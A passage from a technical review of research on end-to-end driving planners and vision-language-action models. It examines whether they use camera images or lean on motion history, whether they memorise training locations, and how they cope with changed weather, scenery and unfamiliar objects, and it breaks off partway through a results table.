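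Most of the models did poorly from video alone. Winter and colleagues scored them by macro-F1, which weights the three classes equally, and random answers would score about 33%. Qwen3-VL scored 40.9% on current speed with five frames and 82.0% when the prompt also stated the true speed. When they replaced the true speed with one from a wrong class, performance fell sharply on both questions. They concluded that a stated speed often overrides the visual evidence.

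This result is limited evidence about driving for two reasons. The prompt presented the number as fact and included no instruction to check it, so relying on it was a fair reading of the instructions. The models also answered questions about speed rather than planning paths.

Even so, Winter and colleagues could recover the car's current speed from the networks' internal activations. A simple linear readout was accurate to within 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, while the models' own answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on the task raised its score for current speed from 40.9% to 90.1%. The same kind of training also improved predictions of future speed, but most of that gain remained when they shuffled the frames, so most of it did not come from the motion in the video.

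### Ordinary recordings and staged hazards

A model can drive well in most recorded scenes by continuing the car's current motion, so these scenes don't reveal whether it ignores the images. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested one model on both ordinary recordings and staged hazards. The model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA, takes a single front image and a text prompt with the car's speed and its last three seconds of motion. They tested it open-loop on the nuScenes recordings and closed-loop in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts hazards such as a stationary vehicle in the car's way.

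He and colleagues changed the visual input at test time in three ways. They replaced the whole image with random noise or removed it, reduced its detail by lowering the resolution or dropping some of the tokens, or kept all the tokens but scrambled their arrangement. The table gives selected results. A higher NeuroNCAP score means safer driving, and they gave zero to any run that left the drivable area.

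| Change to the image | nuScenes L2 error (m) | NeuroNCAP score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Replaced with noise | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7 |
| Removed | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3 |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0 |
| 90% of tokens dropped at random | 0.322 | 1.396 | 78.8 |
| Token positions shuffled | 0.317 | 1.310 | 81.4 |
| Large blocks of tokens shuffled | 0.325 | 1.680 | 73.1 |

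On nuScenes, no change to the images raised the open-loop error by more than 2.2 cm. Most effects were larger in NeuroNCAP, and the changes ranked differently by size of effect. Lowering the resolution by 90% added less than 1 cm to the nuScenes error but cut the NeuroNCAP safety score by 31.5%, more than twice the drop from removing the image. A poor image may give the model false information, whereas with no image the model continues based on its past motion.

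Shuffling large blocks of the image raised the safety score by 8%. He and colleagues suggest that a jumbled scene looks more complicated and makes the model drive more cautiously, but they did not test this. The increase could also be due to chance. They ran each scenario 30 times but report no confidence intervals, and some of the results follow no clear order. For example, dropping the 50% of tokens that a pruning method ranked as least important lowered the score by 17.4%, but dropping 90% lowered it by only 6.4%. Differences of a few per cent in this table are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

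The baseline is also poor. The model crashed in 76.6% of scenarios even with perfect images, so it was making little skilled use of vision before they were removed. In one example with a stationary vehicle ahead, the model slowed down when it had the image but continued along its path without it.

He and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to closed-loop feedback. But NeuroNCAP's scenes also differ from those in nuScenes, because its hazards cannot be inferred from the car's past motion. The type of scene may matter more than the feedback, since removing the images barely changed Song and colleagues' closed-loop scores on ordinary nuPlan driving.

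### Noise, masking and missing history in Alpamayo

Three studies have examined two versions of Alpamayo, a 10-billion-parameter VLA from NVIDIA, and their results seem to differ. The model takes video from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation and then generates a path.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj degraded the images given to Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 real driving clips. They tested four strengths of noise, two of fog and two changes of brightness. Dense fog, equivalent to about 100 m of visibility, raised the average error from 2.00 to 2.09 m, and the strongest noise raised it to 2.30 m. Both increases were statistically significant after correction for the eight comparisons. Dense fog moved 47.3% of the plans by more than 5 m in total over their 64 waypoints, and the strongest noise moved 70.6% that far.

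So the images do affect Alpamayo R1's path, but it is harder to tell how much the model depends on them. A car that kept its speed and heading would have had an average error of 6.32 m, and Alpamayo R1 kept 93% of its advantage over that baseline under the strongest noise. It may have extracted enough information from the noisy images or relied on its motion history. The tests can't distinguish these explanations because none of the eight conditions blanked the cameras.

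Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) removed the images completely in one experiment in *CausalDriveBench*. Most of the benchmark consists of questions about nuScenes scenes, such as which road users affect the car's behaviour. In the separate experiment, they masked the image tokens, the motion history and the written reasoning in every combination. They tested Alpamayo-1.5 (a later version of Alpamayo), OpenREAD (another driving VLA) and two general-purpose models.

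With only the reasoning masked, Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed close to the human driver's. It deviated somewhat when the motion history was also masked, and a lot when the images were masked instead. OpenREAD deviated somewhat even with both images and motion history, and a lot without images. Both models therefore used both inputs, and images seemed to matter more. But Chembu and colleagues tested only one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and judged the paths by eye.

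Cercola, Luo and colleagues' *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) found almost the opposite for Alpamayo-1.5 on a larger sample. They removed one input at a time from 120 clips of driving at moderate speed on curving roads and measured how far the plan shifted forwards or backwards, and how far sideways. Removing the motion history shifted the plan forwards or backwards roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. The gap mostly disappeared for sideways shifts. On another 120 clips, which NVIDIA had selected for unusual events such as roadworks and crowds of pedestrians, the forward-or-backward ratio was about twelve.

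Differences in method might explain some of the conflict. Chembu and colleagues compared paths with the human driver's, while Cercola and colleagues compared them with the model's own original plan. Masking tokens also removes all visual input, whereas a blank image still produces tokens. For speed, though, 240 clips with measured shifts are stronger evidence than one scene. Alpamayo-1.5 seems to take its speed mainly from its past motion and to use the cameras more for steering.

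### Detecting a hazard without braking enough

Relying on past motion is harmless while the right speed stays roughly the same. Cercola and colleagues tested a case where it is harmful, in which a moving car has a stationary obstacle in its lane. They used CARLA to build pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the obstacle was there. In 144 scenes with obstacles 8 to 30 m ahead, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. The figure was 65.0% in 91 scenes at new locations.

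A model could fail in this way because it doesn't detect the obstacle, because it can't generate a path that brakes hard enough, or because it can do both but doesn't use the detection when generating the path. Each cause needs a different fix, so Cercola and colleagues tested them separately.

A linear classifier was trained to tell from the network's visual features whether an obstacle was present. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, it would rank them correctly 99.8% of the time. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 m away, some planned paths ran into it. The classifier's success shows that the network contained information about the obstacle's presence, but not that the planner used it.

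Cercola and colleagues then tested whether the model could brake. Alpamayo-1.5 generates a path by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. Without changing the model's weights, they nudged the path at each step towards stopping before the obstacle, whose exact position they supplied. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and the remaining hits were all at 8 m, where a car or truck left too little room to stop. The model could therefore produce the right path when guided towards it.

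That leaves the third explanation, that detecting the obstacle only weakly affects the choice of speed. It has some effect, since at 8 m most of the plans braked almost to a stop, but too late to stay clear of the obstacle.

The failure also occurred in closed-loop driving, where the model could correct itself as it approached. Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in 24 simulated reconstructions of real drives. This raised frontal collisions from about one in four runs to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid the vehicle. In a stricter test, they stopped a car that was already driving ahead in the recording. Of 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a crash, Alpamayo-1.5 hit the stopped car in 13, after slowing by about 2 m/s. With the nudging switched on, it hit none.

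The evidence from real recordings is less convincing. In 273 recorded situations with a stationary object ahead, the length of the planned path correlated with the car's speed (rank correlation 0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). However, most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required the car to brake, so a good driver's path would not have depended on the distance either.

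All the hazards that required braking were synthetic. Cercola and colleagues explain that real recordings contain very few moments when a car is still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed, because human drivers slow down early. This scarcity probably affects training too, since such recordings give a model few examples in which the car's past speed and the obstacle ahead would lead to different plans.

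### Whether written reasoning affects the path

VLAs might still use their images indirectly, by describing the scene in words and then planning from the description. The experiments mostly count against this. When Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in their model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, its closed-loop score fell from 92.38 to 92.17. They also trained a model by rewarding it for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users nearby. Its reasoning mentioned over 70% of them, but a false sideways velocity of 10% still moved its endpoint by 5.77 m.

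Chembu and colleagues inserted five rationales into their green-light scene, including one calling for emergency braking and another for a left turn. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change, even with the images and motion history masked. OpenREAD's path began to follow the rationales only when the images were removed. Cercola and colleagues found a similar mismatch between Alpamayo-1.5's explanations and its planned path when they turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead sideways across the lane. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m.

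Priyadershi and Frtunikj viewed the explanations more favourably. When noise or fog changed Alpamayo R1's explanation, its path moved 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. A changed explanation is therefore a useful warning sign, but a badly corrupted image could alter the explanation and the path independently. They also found that the model's error was 11.8% lower on average when it wrote an explanation than when they cut it off after one token. The model had learned to plan after writing, so the interruption itself may have caused some of the extra error. The two sets of results are compatible if the model plans better after writing an explanation but makes little use of its content.

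### Which models use their images

Neither size nor pretraining distinguishes the models that use their images from those that don't. Song and colleagues' model and Impromptu-VLA both derive from Qwen2.5-VL, a capable vision model, but in ordinary recorded driving both planned almost as well without images as with them.

The effect of removing or replacing the images is better predicted by whether another input already reveals the path. Song and colleagues gave their models the recent motion and the next point on the route, along with still images that could not show speed. The closest thing to a controlled test used VAD, which is not a vision-language-action model. Li and colleagues found that blanking the cameras harmed VAD far more when it had been trained without ego status.

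The scenes also affect how much a model relies on images. ReCogDrive depended heavily on its visual features when Fu and colleagues tested it on NAVSIM. That benchmark filters out the easiest scenes, which makes images more useful to a model trained on it. ReCogDrive also has a separate planner that reads the visual features directly, which may partly explain this dependence.

A model without a speed input can still respond badly to what is ahead. Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, which plans from video and receives no explicit speed. In open-loop tests, far fewer of its planned paths hit obstacles than Alpamayo-1.5's. But in closed-loop driving on the same scenes, it collided as often as Alpamayo-1.5, and it left the road in most runs because it tended to swerve when it should have braked. Senna, a VLA that outputs driving decisions in words, decided to slow down or stop in 12% of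 cases whether or not there was a hazard, though its output often mentioned the stopped vehicle. Changing the speed in its prompt did change how often it braked.

None of these studies trained the same VLA with and without motion history and then swapped the images in both versions. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of motion history on a VLA's use of its cameras from the effects of differences in architecture, training data and benchmark.

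## Driving from memory of familiar places

A camera image shows both the road layout, which stays the same for months, and the current traffic. Blanking the cameras removes both. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache of Bosch, August 2026) separated the two by replacing a planner's live images with stored views from other drives past the same place. Those views show the road but not the current cars, pedestrians or traffic lights.

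### How MemoryDrivoR works

Their model, MemoryDrivoR, is built on DrivoR, a planner that Kirby, Boulch and colleagues introduced in *Driving on Registers* (2026). DrivoR's encoder turns the images from four cameras into 64 tokens, 16 per camera. One part of the planner combines these tokens with ego status and proposes 64 paths. Another part predicts how each path would do on each term of PDMS, and the model picks the path with the best predicted score.

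Löwens and colleagues built the memory by running this encoder over every scene in NAVSIM's training set and storing each scene's 64 tokens with the car's position and heading. The memory covers four cities and takes up 6.3 GB.

At test time the model receives no images. It uses the car's position, which NAVSIM does not normally supply, to retrieve up to ten stored scenes from within 20 m, at most one from each drive. Most of these drives took place several weeks before or after the test scene, so they can't show the traffic in it.

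The planner also needs to know where each view was recorded relative to the car. If the matrix *T* combines a position and a heading, the relative pose of memory *m* at the current moment *t* is

$$T_{m \to t} = T_t^{-1}\, T_m$$

A view from 5 m further along the same lane, for instance, gives a shift of 5 m forwards and no rotation. The model converts this relative pose to a vector and adds it to the stored tokens. A small network then compresses each memory from 64 tokens to 8, and the planner uses the result in place of the camera tokens. Without the relative pose, the model scored 82.6 PDMS on validation scenes, compared with 88.9 for the full version.

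Löwens and colleagues trained MemoryDrivoR's new parts from scratch and fine-tuned its planner for five more epochs, so the model's score doesn't show how much the original DrivoR relies on its cameras.

### Scores on NAVSIM

All the models in this table receive ego status. The middle columns give three of the terms that make up PDMS, as percentages.

| Input besides ego status | No collision | On the road | Progress | PDMS |
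|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live cameras (DrivoR) | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Stored views (MemoryDrivoR) | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| Detailed map (DrivoR) | 97.9 | 96.3 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
| None (DrivoR) | 96.1 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| None (simple network) | 93.1 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 66.4 |

The simple network in the last row tests whether the benchmark shares a problem found on nuScenes, where a network with only ego status matched VAD. In *NAVSIM*, the simple network scored 65.6 in a single run and 66.4 on average over three, while every model with sensors scored above 83. *NAVSIM* also reports that TransFuser scored 81.8 when retrained without speed and acceleration, compared with 83.3 to 84.4 across three runs of the full model. The paper concludes that ego status helps on the benchmark but is not enough to compete.

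MemoryDrivoR's results complicate that conclusion. Without cameras or memory, DrivoR scores 20.8 points lower than with cameras. Adding stored views, still without cameras, recovers 18.2 of those points. The model then outscores several recent camera-based planners, including ReCogDrive (90.8), even though it can't see the traffic. A single stored view works nearly as well, with a score of 89.8.

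The stored views also helped more than a detailed map of lanes, crosswalks and stop lines. Löwens and colleagues suggest that the views also show how crowded a place usually is. Another possible reason is that the planner was originally trained on tokens from this encoder, whereas the map's format was new to it.

### Why four seconds is short enough

A car's initial motion often indicates what the human driver will do over NAVSIM's four-second horizon. For example, a car travelling at 8 m/s and slowing by 2 m/s every second will stop after four seconds, 16 m further on. If the stored views show a stop line about 16 m ahead, continuing to brake is clearly the right plan, even if the model has no input showing that the light is red.

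Löwens and colleagues found that in most scenes where MemoryDrivoR stopped at a red light or a crosswalk, the car was already braking at the start. The human driver had seen the light, and the model received the driver's reaction through ego status. Ego status also conveys the driver's reaction when the car is following another vehicle, and DrivoR avoided collisions in that situation about as well without cameras or memory.

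MemoryDrivoR also drives more cautiously than DrivoR, especially where traffic is usually dense. A slower car meets fewer road users in four seconds, and the penalty for driving slowly is mild. Progress fell by 4.0 points. Since progress has a weight of 5/12 in PDMS, this accounts for roughly 1.7 of the 2.6 PDMS points that MemoryDrivoR lost.

MemoryDrivoR scored only 2.7 points lower than the model with cameras in the 5,409 scenes with a vehicle ahead, and 2.4 points lower in dense traffic. In 135 scenes where another vehicle merged, it scored slightly higher. If the benchmark required reactions to traffic, MemoryDrivoR should have done badly in these scenes.

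The later version of the benchmark, NAVSIMv2, adds a second stage that moves the car to new starting points near the recorded path, renders what the cameras would see there and lets other vehicles react. MemoryDrivoR still scored close to DrivoR, with an EPDMS of 45.0 against 46.7. The second stage lasts only another four seconds, and its starting points still come with a plausible speed and heading.

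### Larger losses in closed-loop tests

Löwens and colleagues ran the same comparison on three closed-loop benchmarks, RealEngine, HUGSIM and Bench2Drive. RealEngine and HUGSIM are simulators that reconstruct recorded streets as realistic 3D scenes. They used the NAVSIM models on these two without further training, but retrained for Bench2Drive. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Cameras | Memory | Neither |
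|---|---|---|---|
| RealEngine, open-loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added hazards | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| RealEngine, two cars driven by the model | 63.9 | 43.4 | 51.9 |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes scenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they use the same 14 scenes and short horizon. Driving from memory scored as well as driving with cameras in the open-loop test, but 16 points lower in the closed-loop test. After the first step of a closed-loop test, the speed and acceleration come from the model's own driving, so they no longer reflect the human driver's reactions. Löwens and colleagues also note that the models drift into situations unlike their training data, which probably accounts for some of the loss.

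When hazards were added, models driving from memory did worse than models with neither memory nor sight of the road. A model that has memorized the road but can't see a newly inserted car may drive into it more confidently, whereas a model with neither makes less progress. However, there were only 21 of these tests, and 28 with two cars.

On Bench2Drive, MemoryDrivoR completed 9.5% of routes without an infraction, compared with 30.5% for DrivoR. Every route starts from a standstill, so the initial speed carries no information. Among situation types with at least 25 routes, the gap was largest where the car had to respond to something: 36.3 points with pedestrians and cyclists, 34.2 with cut-ins and sudden obstacles, and 33.2 at controlled junctions. MemoryDrivoR completed all five routes on which a vehicle cuts in from a motorway slip road, because slowing down before the merge always works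 there.

The Bench2Drive comparison is not fully equal because the two models select paths by different rules. Without cameras, MemoryDrivoR often stayed parked, so Löwens and colleagues made it pick the path with the most predicted progress and ignore predicted safety. This raised its driving score from 26.6 to 34.7. They left DrivoR's rule unchanged because the same adjustment did not help it.

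HUGSIM shows that closed-loop driving doesn't by itself require a view of the traffic. Driving from memory lowered the score by only 4.2 points, even though episodes lasted up to 56 seconds. The 87 scenarios come from 12 routes, most of them straight, and even the model with neither input scored 29.1.

### Separating the training and test streets

MemoryDrivoR relies on views stored from other drives past the test locations. A planner without a memory bank could benefit from the same overlap if its weights had stored the layout of those places during training. When Löwens and colleagues added stored views to DrivoR's live images, its NAVSIM score stayed at 93.7. Either the live images already contained everything useful in the stored views, or the network's weights already stored the layout of the places.

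Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) tested the second possibility in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. In November 2026 they released a new split that reduces this overlap to 0.2% by assigning whole areas of each city to training, validation or testing. All four cities appear in all three sets, so a model still trains on Singapore's left-hand traffic, for example, but not on the streets where it is tested.

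Poh and colleagues trained each model twice, once on the original split and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. Comparing scores from each split's own test set would have been misleading because the two sets contain different scenes. Of the two versions, only the one trained on the original split might have seen the same places on other drives.

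| Model | Original split (PDMS) | Disjoint split (PDMS) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and LiDAR) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much the other differences between the training sets matter. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser three times on each split, and the loss appeared in every pairing of runs. They trained DrivoR only once per split, but its loss is about six times the standard deviation of 0.56 points between TransFuser runs in *NAVSIM*.

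The best evidence that familiarity with the place caused the loss comes from dividing the test scenes by whether a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 m in the same direction. In the 6,769 scenes where one had, training on the disjoint split instead lowered DrivoR's score by 4.0 points and DiffusionDrive's by 6.9. In the other 1,172 scenes, DrivoR lost 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and DiffusionDrive lost 0.7. If the original training set had simply produced better drivers, the losses should have been similar in both groups. For Ego-MLP, the difference between the groups was small enough to be chance.

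About half of DrivoR's loss came from plans that left the road by less than 0.5 m. Even an error this small reduces a scene's PDMS to zero. The share of DrivoR's plans that scored zero rose from 2.7% to 5.5%, while its average on the remaining scenes fell by only 0.7 points. Remembering a street seems to help mainly with positioning the car precisely on the road.

### Map features outside the cameras' view

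DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also output a map of their surroundings, so Poh and colleagues could check whether the maps showed roads that weren't visible in the camera images. About 65% of the mapped area was outside every camera image or hidden behind something. The score is intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true roads overlap divided by the area that either covers, so a perfect map scores 1.

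| Model and training split | Visible road | Hidden road |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, original | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| DiffusionDrive, disjoint | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Latent TransFuser, original | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Latent TransFuser, disjoint | 0.54 | 0.40 |

A model can predict some hidden road because roads usually continue, and the versions trained on the disjoint split still scored 0.40 and 0.48 on it. But DiffusionDrive trained on the original split mapped hidden road almost as accurately as visible road. It mapped hidden lane centre lines better than visible ones (0.35 against 0.32), while the disjoint-split version scored 0.10 on the hidden ones. Both models use only current input, so they couldn't have relied on views from a few seconds earlier. In one example, the models trained on the original split correctly mapped a junction that was out of view.

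This shows that the networks stored the layout of particular places, but an accurate map doesn't always produce a better plan. Poh and colleagues found that models can drive well with poor maps. They also retrained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser without the mapping task, to check whether that task had caused the memorisation. DiffusionDrive's drop in score on the disjoint split hardly changed (from 5.6 to 5.5 points), and Latent TransFuser's grew from 3.5 to 5.8 points. DrivoR draws no map, so its driving scores are the only evidence that it memorised places.

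### Whether the two papers conflict

Löwens and colleagues had also tested whether memorised locations explained DrivoR's scores. When they removed all of Pittsburgh from its training data, its EPDMS on the Pittsburgh scenes in NAVSIMv2 rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they removed two of Bench2Drive's simulated towns from the training data and tested the model there, its driving score hardly changed (61.0 to 61.2). They concluded that memorisation was "an unlikely primary explanation".

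| | Löwens and colleagues | Poh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Places held out | Pittsburgh; two simulated towns | Areas within each of four cities |
| Test scenes | Recorded and re-rendered; simulated | Recorded only |
| Models with sensors | DrivoR | DrivoR, DiffusionDrive, Latent TransFuser |
| Controls | Same model with the places included | The same, plus a model without sensors and places no training drive had passed |
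| Effect on DrivoR | +3.7 EPDMS; +0.2 driving score | −3.4 PDMS |

Part of the disagreement is about wording. Memorisation is not the main source of DrivoR's score in either paper, since the model scored 89.7 at unfamiliar places and only 72.9 without cameras. But a 3.4-point benefit is still large on a leaderboard where the best models are often less than a point apart.

The measurements conflict, however. Poh and colleagues found that DrivoR lost 9.1 points on the disjoint split (95% interval 5.3 to 13.0) in the Pittsburgh scenes where an original training drive had passed. Löwens and colleagues found a gain for the same model in the same city.

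Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser. On NAVSIM's recorded Pittsburgh scenes, DiffusionDrive lost 10.8 points and Latent TransFuser lost 10.6, but each lost less than one point in the other cities. On the recorded first stage of NAVSIMv2, they lost 19.4 and 15.9 points of EPDMS. Holding out Pittsburgh can therefore produce a large loss on both the older score and EPDMS. The remaining differences are DrivoR itself and the second stage, whose re-rendered scenes start away from the recorded path. A remembered route may be less useful from there, or the model may not recognise the place as easily. The experiment did not include DrivoR or the second stage.

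DrivoR's gain may also be unrelated to places. Kirby and colleagues found that its NAVSIMv2 validation score fell when they trained it for longer or on more data, although their validation set had only seven scenes. Removing Pittsburgh could therefore have raised the score by reducing the amount of training, hiding a loss from unfamiliar streets. The gain could also be due to chance. The first stage contains only 174 Pittsburgh scenes, and the interval around Latent TransFuser's loss on them spans 13 points. Löwens and colleagues give no interval for DrivoR's 3.7-point gain.

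Poh and colleagues provide much stronger evidence about recorded NAVSIM scenes. They tested more models on far more scenes and found almost no loss except where memory could help. They did not test Bench2Drive, so their results don't contradict the finding there.

### A new street or a new city

Holding out a whole city deprives the model of examples of that city's lane widths, junctions and driving habits, as well as familiarity with its streets. Even Ego-MLP, which can't recognise a street, lost 3.3 points on NAVSIM's Pittsburgh scenes when Poh and colleagues removed the city from its training data.

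Results on nuScenes suggest that these other changes can matter more than the loss of familiar streets. When Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive on a disjoint split that mixed Boston and Singapore, its L2 error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 m and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a SparseDrive trained only on Boston had an error of 0.61 m there and 1.06 to 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The comparison is rough because the test scenes differ.

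How much error rises in a new city also depends on which city the model was trained in. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained another camera-based planner, LAW, on one city at a time. When trained on Boston, LAW had an error of 0.60 m in Boston and 5.86 m in Singapore. When trained on Singapore, it had an error of 0.87 m in Singapore and 1.11 m in Boston. The streets were equally unfamiliar both ways, so place memory can't explain why error rose about tenfold in one direction and by only about a quarter in the other. These are single training runs, and the increase varied widely with the image encoder. The disjoint split of NAVSIM is a cleaner test of place memory because it changes the streets while keeping the same cities.

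### Retrieval with a wrong position

Neither Löwens and colleagues nor Poh and colleagues tested retrieval from a plausible but wrong place, such as the previous junction. The closest experiment added random errors to the car's position and to the positions in MemoryDrivoR's memory bank. With typical errors of 1.5 m along the road and 0.75 m across it, the score fell from 91.1 to 86.9 PDMS. With the largest errors, it fell to 78.5, or 84.2 if the model had trained with heavy noise. With the smaller errors, the model probably still retrieved views of the right street but misjudged where it was relative to them.

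A falsification test would be most informative on the version of DrivoR that receives both live images and stored views. MemoryDrivoR has no cameras, so it would probably plan from wrong stored views. In the combined version, stored views from another street would conflict with the live images, and the planned path would show which input the planner followed. Löwens and colleagues hid the live images from this version 20% of the time during training, so it had learned to plan from memory when necessary.

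The models that Poh and colleagues tested have no memory bank and receive no map position. They can recognise a street only from their sensor data, so the equivalent test would change the appearance of a familiar street while keeping its layout.

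## Changes of scenery and irrelevant objects

The background of a driving scene is whatever can change without changing the correct path, such as the colour of a building or a mailbox beside the road.

What counts as background is often unclear. Rain changes how a scene looks, but it also lengthens the braking distance, so a careful driver slows down. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow and dusk. They treated the human driver's original path as correct in every style, though the driver might have gone more slowly in heavy snow. Their method separates appearance from road layout, which ordinary tests in rain rarely do because the rainy recordings usually come from different streets.

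In one standard CARLA scenario, a parked car always pulls out. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) found in *PlanT 2.0* that their planner had learned to brake before the car moved. CARLA arranges the parked cars in this scenario in a way that occurs nowhere else, so the planner could predict the move from the arrangement. Braking early caused a new problem, because CARLA times the parked car's move by the approaching car's speed. When the approaching car was less than 6 m away and the parked car still hadn't moved, the planner planned to drive past at 36 km/h.

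### Changing one condition or several

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, described driving conditions by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the nearby agents are cars or animals. They trained small networks under one combination of these factors, usually a rural scene with cars on a dry summer day, and tested them with one, two or three factors changed.

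The tests ran closed-loop in VISTA, a simulator that re-renders real recordings from the simulated car's current position. A run lasted 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and counted as a success unless something, such as the car leaving the road, ended it early. The networks received only images, with no speed reading or navigation command.

| Single change | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
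| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |

The largest of these involves more than a change of background, since city streets require different paths from country roads. Darkness, which leaves the road layout unchanged, harmed performance about as much.

The effects of combined changes were not additive. Moving from a rural day to an urban night lowered success by 28.6%, less than either change alone (the two separate drops sum to 62%). Other combinations caused much larger drops, such as 81.0% for networks trained in spring and tested on a summer night.

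Mallak and Maalouf's most robust network succeeded in 60.6% of city runs on a dry day, 84.8% at night and 80.7% in daytime rain. They suggest that street lighting may make a city easier to see at night, but that can't explain why rain helped. VISTA replays real drives, so changing a condition also means changing the recording, and a simpler explanation may be that the dry urban recordings contained harder roads. The amount of training data also varied. The network trained on autumn driving, for example, learned from a single recording, which may be why a change from autumn to spring lowered success by 84.6%.

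### Which training choices helped

Image features from a large pretrained network made the biggest difference. Mallak and Maalouf compared networks trained from scratch with ones that received features from BLIP-2, a vision-language model whose weights they left unchanged. The table shows the percentage of successful runs by the number of changed factors.

| Network | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
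| Convolutional network | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Transformer, one frame | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

The transformer with 16 frames performed almost as well after the first change as before it. Mallak and Maalouf interpret this as resilience, but the model already failed 39% of runs in the conditions it was trained for, which left less room for its performance to fall.

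BLIP-2 took over two seconds per image, too slow for driving. Features from CLIP, another pretrained model, were far faster to compute and nearly as robust on average (86.4% against BLIP-2's 88.5%). Wang and colleagues also found, on their redrawn NAVSIM scenes, that three full-size planners of different designs performed much more consistently when a frozen pretrained network, DINOv3, replaced their image encoders.

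The evidence for other training choices is weaker. Mallak and Maalouf recommend winter data for isolated changes because, with one factor changed, a network trained in winter snow succeeded in 98.0% of runs, compared with 65.5% for one trained in summer. But in their detailed results, only one test condition differed from winter snow by a single factor, with animals replacing cars. The summer network's single changes included night and city driving, which are much harder. Averaged over all tests, the summer network did slightly better (52.4% against 50.9%).

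They also attribute a gain of 11.8 points to increasing the number of recordings from 5 to 14, but the smaller set was recorded in spring and the larger in summer. With summer recordings in both sets, the gain was 4.8 points. More varied training data also helped. Adding night drives to the BLIP-2 network's training raised its daytime success rate in the city from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered it by 1.7 points in the original conditions.

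### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

A simulator can change one thing while keeping the road and traffic the same. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) used this in *Fail2Drive* to build 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario or none. The other has the same location and traffic but one unfamiliar element.

The 17 kinds of scenario fall into four groups:

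- **Irrelevant objects.** The car should drive on as normal. Examples are roadworks beside its lane, a crowd standing on the pavement, and a picture of a child on a bus shelter.
- **Unfamiliar obstacles.** The car must steer around something, as on the paired route, but the obstacle looks different or stands at an unusual angle.
- **Unfamiliar reasons to brake.** An animal crosses in place of a pedestrian, for example, or stickers partly cover a stop sign.
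- **Rare behaviour.** The car must do something it has seldom or never seen in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

Only the first group adds background objects. In the second and third groups, the obstacle matters but its appearance mostly does not. In the fourth, the correct behaviour changes.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and analysed the four best in detail. HiP-AD uses six cameras, and SimLingo is a vision-language-action model with one front camera. TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, uses cameras and LiDAR. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects from the simulator. The first two result columns show scores on the standard and the changed routes. The remaining columns show the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate on the changed routes, with the change from the paired routes in brackets.

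| Model | Driving score | Success (%) | Irrelevant objects | Unfamiliar obstacles | Rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 56.7 | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) |
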